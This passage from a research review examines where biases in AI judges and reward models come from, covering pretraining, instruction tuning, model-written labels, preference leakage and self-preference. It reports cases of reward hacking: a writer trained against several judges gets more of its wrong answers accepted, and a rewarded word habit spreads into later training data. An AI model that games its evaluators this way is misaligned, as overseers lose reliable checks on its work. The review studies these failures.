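The judge may still have learned a bias. The researchers don't report how well it agreed with people on the 1,470 newly resolved pairs, where a new preference could have decided the winner. They also don't say whether the extra flips favoured one position. And if the crowd-written arguments rarely differed in their use of "must", a stronger preference for the word would have had little effect on the verdicts. A direct test would run both versions of the judge on pairs of arguments that differ only in how firmly they are worded.

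The training rewarded the model's arguments and not the accuracy of its verdicts, so the change in judging was a side effect of the writer and judge sharing weights. The model became steadier in choosing between actions but less steady in choosing between arguments. The experiment can't show whether sharing weights strengthened the writer's new style, because no run used a fixed judge. If a writer trained against a fixed copy of the original judge adopted the style just as strongly, that would suggest the feedback from writer to judge had not strengthened it.

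The results also come from one small model, with one run of each version. The use of "must" and "should" rose by about the same amount in both versions, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but chance can greatly affect the results of such training. When Zhou repeated the mathematics experiment with a Gemma model, the judge's acceptance rate rose clearly in three of five runs and didn't rise in the other two.

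### How a habit can return through training data

A model's writing habit can reappear in a judge that doesn't share its weights, because developers may train a successor on the model's texts and then build a judge from that successor. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes part of this process for single words rather than arguments. In 76.2% of the datasets that the company checked, a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality also favoured outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins.

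The Nerdy setting accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the words also became more common in samples without it, by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI later found many examples containing the words in GPT-5.5's supervised training data. Although GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, it used the words more often than GPT-5.4.

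This shows that a rewarded habit can spread beyond its original setting and enter later training data. It doesn't show how much that data contributed to the increase in GPT-5.5, because its training began before OpenAI had found and removed the reward. OpenAI also doesn't report whether any judge began to rate text mentioning goblins more highly. For arguments, the missing evidence is a comparison between a judge built from a model trained on firmly worded texts and a judge built from the same model trained without those texts.

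Training a writer with several judges can make it less fitted to any one judge's biases, but *Confidence and Disagreement in Rubrics as Rewards* (2026) cautions that combining judges reduces their individual biases without removing shared ones. When Zhou trained a writer to satisfy judges from three model families at once, the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A fourth judge not used in training also accepted more of the writer's wrong answers.

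*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) instead pools answers from several writers and uses the most common one as the reference for rewards. This works only if answers can match, and two arguments for closing Market Street will rarely be the same even when they give similar reasons.

Reinforcement learning can also reduce a judge's biases if the reward doesn't come from the judge itself. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* describes training a judge on pairs of answers altered to make the worse one look better. GPT-4o first supplies 100 examples of suitable reasoning for each type of bias. Reinforcement learning then rewards the judge for choosing the answer already labelled as better.

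## What is inherited from pretraining

An AI judge's biases may come from its pretraining text rather than from the human labels, reward models and reinforcement learning used later. In ordinary writing, length, citations and an assured tone often go with authority, as they do in most textbooks and court judgments. A model could learn this association just by learning to predict text, without any labels for which of two answers is better.

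Suppose someone gives a pretrained model the two Market Street arguments, followed by the words "The stronger argument is". If similar passages in its training data usually go on to praise the longer argument, or the one that cites a county survey, the model will tend to name that argument. Later training would only teach the model to answer users' questions, so its answers would show the same preference.

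*LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* describes cognitive biases as "pervasive in language", so a model probably picks up some of them from text alone. But the experiments that test this explanation measure decisions, judgments of validity and preferences for single words, and none compares a long argument with a short one.

### Latent and observed bias

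A pretrained model that responds to the Market Street question with a third argument shows no preference for either side, but it might still have one that appears once it learns to give verdicts. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, call this hidden tendency latent bias and define it as the internal behavioural patterns a model acquires during pretraining. Observed bias is how those patterns show up in the model's outputs.

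The distinction means that finding no bias in a pretrained model doesn't prove that a tuned model won't inherit one from it. It also makes the pretraining hypothesis hard to refute, because its defenders can say that any bias that appears after tuning was latent all along.

The hypothesis that these biases come mainly from pretraining can be tested by comparing which models share them. If it is correct, two different pretrained models should end up with different biases even after training on the same instruction data, and one pretrained model should end up with similar biases whichever instruction data it is trained on. If the instruction data is the main source, models trained on the same instruction data should have similar biases even when their pretraining differs.

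### Swapping the instruction data

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested these predictions by cross-tuning, or training each of two models on the other's dataset to see whether a bias follows the model or the data. They used OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and T5-11B, from Google. The datasets were Tulu-2, a collection of conversations between users and an assistant, and Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language-processing tasks. The researchers trained each model on each dataset three times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines chance details such as the order of the examples.

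They then scored the resulting 12 models on 32 cognitive biases, mostly in business decisions. Each test compares a neutral question with a version designed to trigger the bias. For anchoring, the neutral question asks a quality manager how much testing equipment to allocate to a new protocol. The other version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answers shifted the way people's typically do.

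Each model now had a list of 32 scores, and the researchers could measure how far apart any two lists were. To see which models belonged together, they used the silhouette score. If a model's average distance from the rest of its own group is a, and its average distance from the other group is b, then:

silhouette = (b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

The score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score near 1 means the groups are compact and far apart, and a score near 0 means they overlap so much that a model is about as close to the other group as to its own.

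Grouping the models by pretrained model gave a silhouette score of 0.104, and grouping them by instruction dataset gave 0.028. Random groups averaged 0.014. Only the grouping by pretrained model was statistically significant, and an algorithm that looked for the best two groups without knowing the models' histories scored no higher. But 0.104 is close to zero. On average, models with the same pretrained model were only about 11% closer to each other than models with different ones, and models that shared an instruction dataset were about 4% closer.

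Chance in training explains part of the overlap. On status quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, the three runs of OLMo on Tulu-2 scored −0.53, −0.44 and +0.27. Averaging over seeds removes some of this noise and shows that individual biases behaved differently:

| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing effect | +0.52 | +0.47 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
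| Belief bias on valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | +0.08 | +0.10 |
| Loss aversion | +0.19 | −0.09 | +0.17 | −0.02 |

The framing effect (responding differently to equivalent facts when they are worded differently) and belief bias (judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable) varied with the pretrained model. Loss aversion (giving losses more weight than equal gains) varied with the dataset.

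The published averages also allow a rough comparison across all 32 biases. The squared differences between the two pretrained models add up to about 0.56, and those between the two instruction datasets add up to about 0.38. Variation between seeds would account for about 0.2 of each total. Subtracting it leaves about 0.36 and 0.18, so the pretrained model seems to have mattered about twice as much as the instruction data.

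The training method may have limited how much the data influenced the models. To save money, the researchers used LoRA, which keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains a smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. Their T5 trained on Flan scored +0.11 on the framing effect, but the original Flan-T5, which Google trained in full, scored +0.44. That is higher than the original tuned OLMo's +0.35, so the clearest difference in the table between the two pretrained models may appear only when the tuning is light.

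Itzhak and colleagues checked their result on six fully tuned models that other groups had released. Three came from Llama 2 and three from Mistral, and each was tuned on either Tulu-2 or a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Grouping by pretrained model again gave the higher silhouette, 0.096 compared with 0.014. This is encouraging because these models don't share the limits of LoRA. However, six models can be split into two groups of three in only ten ways, so the split by pretrained model would have a one-in-ten chance of coming out best even if neither factor mattered.

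The study also can't show that the models' pretraining data caused the difference. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as pretraining data, and any of these differences could affect how a model responds to tuning. The researchers swapped instruction data but not preference data, so they did not test the effect of preference tuning. The tests mostly had the models make a decision, such as how much equipment to allocate, rather than compare two arguments.

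### The same preference data, different favourite words

Christian and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, tested preference data by studying ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and the others on Meta's Llama. They gave each model questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score possible one-word answers.

A dictionary compiled by psychologists includes words of agency, which concern individual goals (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability"), and words of communion, which concern relationships (such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). Reward models built on Llama ranked the agency words higher than reward models built on Gemma did, and the Gemma models ranked the communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing ever, so the models weren't simply responding to familiar words.

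The difference was medium-sized, but it affected the highest-scoring answers. On average, the ten top-scoring words for the Gemma group included five words of communion and none of agency. The Llama group averaged 3.7 words of communion and 2.3 of agency. The same developer trained two of the reward models on the same preference data, yet one gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and the other to forms of "freedom".

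These reward models started from instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Llama, so an inherited preference may have come from instruction tuning rather than pretraining. To check, Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that a small Gemma and a small Llama assigned to 82 nouns as answers to the same questions. They found the same split in the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions. This is better evidence of inheritance than the cross-tuning study offers, because the researchers measured the preference before any later training.

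They also searched the models' full vocabulary for the words on which the two families differed most, using the log ratio of two models' probabilities as an implicit reward score. The raw ratio is misleading for words that neither model would ever produce, so they multiplied it by the word's average probability:

weighted score = ½ (p + q) × (log q − log p)

Here p is the word's probability under Gemma and q is its probability under Llama. If Gemma gives a word a 30% chance and Llama gives it 60%, the log ratio is 0.69 and the weighted score is 0.31. If a meaningless string has a one-in-a-trillion chance under Gemma and a one-in-a-billion chance under Llama, its log ratio is ten times as large, but its weighted score is practically zero.

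Among more than 85,000 candidates scored with instruction-tuned versions of the two small models, "Freedom" had the highest weighted score and "Love" the second lowest. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of larger and smaller models from the two families, and the gap generally grew with model size.

The marker that begins bold type had the lowest score of all, which means that the small Gemma was much more likely than Llama to open its one-word answer in bold. A reward model built on that Gemma could inherit this rhetorical tendency. But the models compared were instruction-tuned, so the tendency may have come from examples of assistant answers rather than from pretraining. The difference was also close to zero for the two larger Gemma models.

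### How much preference data it takes

To test whether preference data could remove the inherited difference, Christian and colleagues trained reward models from an instruction-tuned Gemma and an instruction-tuned Llama with identical settings, saving each model every 1,000 steps. When they trained on about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork collection, the gap between the two models was widest at the start. It narrowed over about the first third of training, as the Gemma model raised its scores for agency words and the Llama model raised its scores for communion words, and then stayed roughly constant.

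Training on more data reduced the difference between Gemma and Llama. In separate models trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 pairs from a second collection, the difference took roughly 100,000 pairs to fade. The source of the pairs mattered little. An exploratory test added a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which favoured communion words even more strongly than Gemma did. Its gap with the other two did not close at the largest amount of data, and on Skywork it may have widened.

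Two other reward models, which different researchers trained on more than 630,000 pairs, still showed a striking gap. Their training method is designed to preserve the starting model's ability to generate text, and it may also preserve that model's preferences. The figure of 100,000 pairs therefore applies to one measure, two small models and one way of training them.

A single word is also very different from an argument. Christian and colleagues cite earlier work that found a similar pattern in longer answers optimised for the highest possible score, but those too were answers to questions about the best and worst things. A preference for "freedom" might help the argument for keeping Market Street open if its writer mentioned the freedom to drive into town, and a preference for "community" might help the other side. The judge would be biased by wording if the word only restated a reason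 already given. If the word introduced a new reason, the judge would be favouring certain values rather than length or lists.

### Biases that appear with tuning

Two other studies compared models before and after further training and reached nearly the opposite conclusion about where biases come from. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023), which shares three researchers with the cross-tuning study, tested pretrained models and their tuned versions on belief bias and two decision-making biases.

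The test of belief bias comes closest to judging arguments. One example is the argument that all diamonds are gems and some gems are transparent, so some diamonds are transparent. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the transparent gems might all be of other kinds. People and models are more likely to spot the error when the same argument is about invented things such as "zints". One score in the table is how much more often a model accepts valid arguments with believable conclusions than valid arguments about invented things. The other is how much more often it rejects invalid arguments when their conclusions are unbelievable.

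The certainty effect is a preference for a sure outcome over a risky one with a higher average value. Someone who shows it prefers a guaranteed $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000.

| Model | Certainty effect | Belief bias, valid arguments | Belief bias, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, pretrained | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002), instruction-tuned | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
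| GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003), also tuned on human feedback | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5, pretrained | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5, instruction-tuned | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Mistral 7B, pretrained | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, instruction-tuned | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Every tuned model scored higher than its pretrained version on all three measures, although two of the differences were not statistically significant. Itzhak and colleagues concluded that tuning introduces or amplifies such biases. The comparison between the two GPT-3.5 models suggests that human feedback can add to the effect of instruction tuning, but OpenAI never published full details of how the models differed.

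A score near zero can also mean that a model isn't doing the task. If it calls half of all arguments valid without following any of them, the believability of the conclusion can't affect its answers. Similarly, in another of the tests, the pretrained GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time. Among the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models, those that judged validity more accurately were also more biased. Tuning may therefore have made the models competent enough for an existing bias to show.

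Pretrained models might have a latent bias that appears only when the question is clear. This was partly tested by putting a few examples in the prompt to show the models the format of the task. Most bias scores stayed low, which is evidence against a latent bias. The exception was Mistral's certainty effect, which rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's 0.29. In that case, the pretrained model could produce the full bias without tuning.

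### Moral choices and chat tuning

In the second study, on moral advice, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave people and models the same dilemmas and found two biases in the models. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* reports an omission bias, which is a preference for doing nothing, and a tendency to answer "no" both to a question and to its reverse. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with the second bias answers "no" when asked whether the person should leave the call to help, and also when asked whether the person should stay on it.

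*New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments. The first compared GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 with 285 people on 13 moral dilemmas. The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did, and people showed no general preference for "no". A second experiment with reworded dilemmas and a third with everyday conflicts from Reddit gave similar results.

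The last experiment compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find out where the biases came from. One was only pretrained, one was also tuned for use as a chatbot, and the third, Centaur, was tuned on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases. Since Centaur was also tuned, this suggests that the biases depend on the content of the tuning.

The evidence comes from one model family. Chatbot tuning also combines instruction tuning with preference tuning, so the experiment can't show which of the two was responsible. Maier told Dolan that the biases came from efforts to make the model behave in ways the company and its users considered good. That is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that raters passed on their own habits, since the people in the study had no yes–no bias. Training a model to refuse harmful requests might have made "no" more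 likely in general, but the experiment did not test this.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) pointed out in *OMIT the Action* that 13 dilemmas are too few for reliable estimates, and built a test with 218. For each dilemma, the model answers whether someone should start something, and then whether they should stop it when it is about to happen anyway. Answering "no" both times counts as omission bias. The rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had the lower rate. For Llama 3.1, the rate was 49.1% with 8 billion parameters and 11.0% with 70 billion.

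Models from one family can differ greatly in the size of the bias despite presumably similar chat tuning, so the tuning doesn't determine that size. But Lee and colleagues tested only tuned models, so their results can't show whether the bias came from pretraining. Their measure also can't separate the two biases that Cheung and colleagues found, a tendency to say "no" and a preference for doing nothing, because "no" always means doing nothing in Lee and colleagues' questions.

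The two biases affect a judge of arguments differently. Deciding which Market Street argument is better doesn't call for a yes or a no, so the yes–no bias has no obvious way to affect the verdict. Omission bias does, because keeping the street open means leaving things as they are. A judge with this bias could favour that side however well the other argued, and would again be reacting to the conclusion rather than the style.

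### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies making different comparisons. *Instructed to Bias* compared the same model before and after tuning, while the cross-tuning study compared tuned models with one another. The belief-bias scores on valid arguments are consistent with both conclusions. Before tuning, OLMo scored 0.04 and T5 scored −0.03, so neither had much observed bias. After tuning, OLMo scored about −0.2 and T5 about +0.1, and the choice of tuning dataset made almost no difference. Tuning produced the bias, but the pretrained model determined its direction.

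OLMo's negative score is also an exception to the pattern in *Instructed to Bias*, where tuning always increased human-like belief bias. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky chose OLMo partly because its scores moved the other way. The claim that tuning amplifies human biases is therefore too general, even for the kinds of bias it was first based on.

This evidence doesn't prove that OLMo and T5 had opposite latent biases. Both might have started without such a bias and learned different things from the same examples because their architectures or earlier training differed. The evidence for a latent bias is stronger when the bias is detectable before tuning, as with Mistral's certainty effect and the word preferences of Gemma and Llama. It is weakest for omission bias, which the pretrained Llama 3.1 didn't show.

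Different biases may have different origins. When Zhang and colleagues removed the formatted pairs from their training data, the resulting reward model had almost no preference for bold type or lists, so little of that bias came from the instruction-tuned Llama 3 it started from. But the starting models' preferences for agency or communion words persisted after training on tens of thousands of pairs.

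One possible reason is that preference data often pairs a formatted answer with a plain one, which provides plenty of evidence about formatting, but rarely includes pairs that differ only in whether they say "freedom" or "love". Training changes scores only where the labels provide such evidence, so the starting model's tendencies may remain elsewhere. This would fit how the gap between Gemma and Llama narrowed early and then stopped narrowing on Skywork. It might also explain why the reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred longer answers, even though their training labels apparently showed no such preference.

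If that is right, inherited habits are likely to survive in how models judge arguments, because preference data consists mostly of answers to general requests. Labels on recipes and code would do little to correct a pretrained association between citations and good reasoning. This is a conjecture, since none of these studies varied an argument's citations, length or tone and then compared the pretrained model's preference with that of the judge built from it.

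An experimenter could test whether a pretrained model prefers confident arguments, even if it can't follow instructions, by measuring the probability it assigns to an approving comment right after an argument and right after a more certain-sounding version of the same argument. Older pretrained models would give the clearest result. Recent ones such as Olmo 3 were trained on some instruction data, so they could have learned the preference from an assistant's answers rather than from ordinary text.

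## Labels from other models and the pull of familiar text

A judge can learn a bias from another model even if the two share no pretraining. If GPT-4.1 labels the better of two answers for a preference dataset, any bias it has toward longer answers or lists may affect the labels, and a judge trained on them can learn the same bias.

A judge may also favour text to which it assigns high probability, such as text in its own style. This bias can arise even when the judge's training labels are unbiased, as long as the writer's style resembles the judge's. It differs from bias learned from another model's labels, which might lead a judge to favour lists, for example, even if it would never write them itself.

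### Preference labels written by a model

Developers already use many model-written labels. GPT-4.1's ratings decided nearly half of Olmo 3 Instruct's preference pairs, and another reward model labelled most of the Skywork collection. When many people label a large dataset, their preferences partly cancel out, but a single model applies the same preferences to every pair.

The Bradley–Terry formula shows how much this could matter for formatting. Suppose two answers are equally good and only one uses markdown. In Soumik's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the markdown answer about 88% of the time if it never called a tie. A reward model fitted exactly to such labels would score the markdown answer 2.0 points higher. The two people who read some of the same pairs picked markdown 57% of the time, which would make the difference only 0.28 points.

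The choice of labeller matters because models differ in their biases. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found a length bias in three model judges but not in a fourth, Skywork. A developer who checks only how often each judge agrees with people could miss this difference.

By deleting the formatted pairs, Zhang and colleagues removed a format bias that had come from GPT-4's labels. The bias doesn't prove that the formatting influenced GPT-4's labels, since the formatted answers may have won for other reasons.

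### Judges and the models they taught

In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours models trained on its own output. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 requests. The researchers trained a pretrained Mistral 7B on each set of answers, producing three "students", and did the same with Qwen 2.5 14B. The three original models then acted as judges, comparing the answers that the students gave to general requests from two chat benchmarks.

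The preference leakage score compares two judges' verdicts on the same student. If a student wins a share w₁ of comparisons when its own teacher judges and w₂ when the other student's teacher judges, then

excess = (w₁ − m) / m, where m = (w₁ + w₂) / 2

and the score is the average excess for the two students. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges and 40% when Gemini does. The excess is (60 − 50) / 50, or 20%. Without ties, the figures for Gemini's student are the mirror image, so the score is also 20%. If GPT-4o's student were simply better and won 70% with both judges, the score would be zero.

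With Mistral students, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. The pattern was similar with Qwen students. Every large score involves Gemini, perhaps because GPT-4o and Llama favor similar text. The score can't show which of two judges is more biased, since one biased judge is enough to raise it.

Li and colleagues then varied the link between the judge and the student, using GPT-4o, Gemini and Mistral:

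| How the judge influenced the student | Score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the answers the student imitated | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge labelled preference pairs | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers appeared only as examples in the student's prompt | −2.7% |

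Only the 5.2% comes from model-written preference labels. The researchers first trained the student on human-written examples. They then took two responses to each request, had GPT-4o or Gemini choose between them, and used DPO to train the student on those choices. In the symmetrical case, 5.2% means a student wins 52.6% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 47.4% when the other teacher does. The −2.7% in the last row suggests that differences of this size might arise by chance, so the 5.2% is weak evidence that a student learns to write responses preferred by the model that labelled its data.

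In the first four rows the student copied prose, so the judge was reading text that resembled its own or a related model's. The judges apparently didn't detect this, since they did little better than guessing, and often worse, when asked to identify their own students' answers. The students did have recognisable styles, because a small classifier trained on the answers named the right student 82.4% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing.

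To see what the judges were responding to, Li and colleagues had Qwen3 8B rewrite the answers. The score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when Qwen neutralised the style, to 9.8% when it neutralised the format, and to 11.2% when it changed the wording. Presentation may therefore explain much of the effect. But Qwen probably also gave every answer some of its own style, which would make the students harder to tell apart whichever feature it was asked to change.

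### Perplexity and the judge's own style

The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, or how surprising a text is to a model. For a text of N tokens, where the model gives each token the probability pᵢ after reading the ones before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

Suppose a judge reads "most of its trade comes from people on foot" and gives the last three words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Their product is 0.08, so the perplexity of the phrase is 1 / 0.08^(1/3), or about 2.3. If the phrase were "folk on foot" and "folk" had a probability of 0.01, with the other two probabilities unchanged, the perplexity would be about 6.3. Both wordings give the same reason for closing Market Street, but the second is much less predictable to the judge.

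Early research offered two explanations of why a judge might favour its own text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, proposed that the judge recognises the text as its own. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 compare news summaries written by themselves, each other and people. GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose with their accuracy at recognising them.

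This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but training the models on unrelated tasks, such as counting vowels, produced recognition and preference scores that followed the same linear relationship. Training for recognition also made the models more confident in their choices, which could have moved both scores together. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove causation.

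Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that models favour their own answers because the text is familiar to them. They used pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena that people had voted on, and sorted the pairs by the difference in perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. Four of the six open models they analysed favoured lower-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. Most of the six treated their own answers and other models' answers about equally when the difference in perplexity was similar, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship.

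However, the researchers could not obtain perplexities for GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference in their study. One of the four models whose judgments closely followed perplexity, oasst-pythia-12b, undervalued its own answers, so favouring predictable text doesn't always make a judge favour itself.

Recognition has improved greatly since then. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right laboratory for 98% of texts generated by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but for at most 35% of texts from eight other laboratories. They usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude. The models weren't asked which texts were better, so the study shows that current judges could act on authorship, but not whether they do. A judge can also favour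 a text without recognising it, as Li and colleagues' results with student models show.

### Is model-written text simply better?

A judge that often picks model-written text may be right to do so. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asked people to compare scientific texts with versions that a language model had tried to improve. Participants tended to prefer the model's versions, especially for clarity and excitement, though they preferred the original in many cases. They disagreed about trustworthiness, with some strongly favouring the human texts and others the model's. Clarity is a fair reason to prefer an abstract, but it isn't part of an argument's merit.

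Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, used human choices to control for this. Models had to recommend one of two products, scientific papers or films, which were really the same item described once by a person and once by a language model. For the products, GPT-4 first extracted a list of features from the human description, and the writing model worked from that list. These are the results when GPT-4 wrote the descriptions:

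| Item | Models choose the version GPT-4 described | People choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Scientific papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

The gap for products is large, but only 13 people took part in the study, with six rating each kind of item, and the researchers call their human comparison preliminary. Models and people chose film summaries written by GPT-3.5 about equally often (56% and 57% of the time). The models making the choices were also older ones, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3.1.

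Human votes can mislead when one side's answers are usually better. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer and 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other answer. Wataoka and colleagues measure self-preference as the difference between these rates, 0.52. But people had chosen GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of the 2,238 pairs. A judge that ignored the texts and picked GPT-4's answer at random in 88% of pairs would score about 0.75. An unrelated judge that expected GPT-4's answers to be good could also score high, so the 0.52 means little without another judge's score on the same pairs.

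Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, looked only at cases in which the judge's own answer was worse than the alternative, and measured how likely the judge was to choose it anyway. They then replaced the judge's answer with another model's answer to the same question, also worse than the alternative. If the judge was just as likely to choose the replacement, it was having trouble with the question rather than favouring its own answer.

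| Judge and task | Chance of choosing its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, summaries from CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | −17.8 |
| GPT-4, summaries from XSum | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general requests | 39.1% | +6.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general requests | 43.5% | +22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, multiple-choice questions | 53.9% | +2.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, multiple-choice questions | 62.0% | +19.3 |

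Across all 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the baseline. The first two rows repeat Panickssery and colleagues' tests, with GPT-5 deciding which summary was worse. GPT-4 was less likely to choose the worse summary when it had written it than when another model had, which is evidence against the idea that it favoured itself on that task. Some self-preference remained elsewhere, particularly in the larger Qwen models, although the 72B model's figure comes from only 50 questions.

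This method compares a judge's own answer with one from another language model. If the judge favours all model-written prose because it is familiar, both answers benefit and the preference cancels out. So although the result is good evidence against much of the reported favouritism toward a judge's own text, it doesn't show that models treat human and model-written prose equally.

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) controlled for answer quality by holding the writer fixed and changing the judge. Models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families judged pairs of answers in both orders. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three. Because the other judges also favored Qwen's answers on average, comparing the Qwen judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would make its bias look much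 larger. Every family's judge still gave its own family more support than the other families' judges did, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

The researchers also checked the result against human choices on 248 pairs where two readers agreed. Adding the human verdict to the analysis barely changed the same-family effect (0.370 before and 0.382 after, in log-odds). The readers agreed on only 266 of the 400 pairs they labelled, so small differences in quality could remain. The study is recent, but the judge models date from 2024.

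Models that judge medical answers also favour their own text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it, even when authorship was hidden. This included Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect.

*CAREBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to child-safety risks, found no strong pattern of frontier models grading models from their own family more leniently. The graders had to decide whether a response was acceptable, and style may influence that decision less than it influences a choice between two texts. Comparing arguments is probably closer to choosing between two texts. Li and colleagues found less leakage on mathematics than on subjective tasks such as writing.

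### What familiarity predicts for unusual prose

Awuni and colleagues' data also give some support to perplexity as the explanation. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 when the judge and writer came from the same family and −1.38 when they didn't, which corresponds to perplexities of about 2 and 4. Controlling for this difference reduced the same-family effect by 61%. The researchers don't claim that predictability caused that share of the effect, because a style that both models learned in training could make a text more predictable and also more likely to be favored by the judge.

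Perplexity also leaves much of a judge's preference unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined how a judge compared answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity and preference, which account for roughly 9 to 16% of the variation. The judge still favoured English over Chinese when the difference in perplexity was the same.

If familiarity matters, a judge should mark down an argument in a dialect that was rare in its training data, even when the reasons are the same. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language and White Mainstream English and found moderate to strong bias against African American Language. This fits the prediction, but labellers who marked the dialect down could also have caused this bias.

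Whether a bias toward predictable text favors plain prose depends on the judge. Short sentences and common words are easy to predict in ordinary text, which should help a plain argument. But for a judge tuned as an assistant, a page of polished advice with an introduction, headings and a balanced conclusion may be more predictable than two blunt sentences about Market Street. Wan and colleagues' study of web passages gives little support to either effect, since neither ease of reading nor predictable wording mattered much, but its models were judging what was true, not which text was better.

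A judge that favors familiar text should usually mark down old-fashioned prose. "The greater part of its custom is brought thither by persons on foot" gives the same reason for closing Market Street as the modern sentence, but most judges would probably find it harder to predict. Famous passages are an exception. A model that has seen a paragraph of John Stuart Mill many times may predict it almost word for word, so it should not mark down Mill's argument as it would an equally good one by a forgotten writer of the same period. A judge that simply disliked old-fashioned wording would mark down both.

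## How to tell the causes apart

If a judge prefers the longer of two Market Street arguments, its verdict doesn't show whether the preference came from raters, another model's labels or pretraining. But these causes lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes one part of the training or the test. The table gives the predictions for a bias toward length, assuming it has only one cause.

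| Suspected cause | Different raters label the same pairs | Labels favour long and short texts equally | Different base model | Successive training stages | Another author gives the same reasons at the same length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tastes of human raters | Bias changes with the raters | Bias fades | Little change | Bias appears with preference tuning | Little change |
| Labels from other models | Bias changes with the labelling model | Bias fades | Little change | Bias appears with training on those labels | Little change |
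| Exaggeration by the reward model | Bias leans the same way as the new labels, but further | Bias fades | Strength may change | Bias exceeds the labels' once the reward model is fitted | Little change |
| Reinforcement learning on a model's own verdicts | Starting bias changes, later growth remains | Less bias to build on | Little change | Bias grows during reinforcement learning | Little change |
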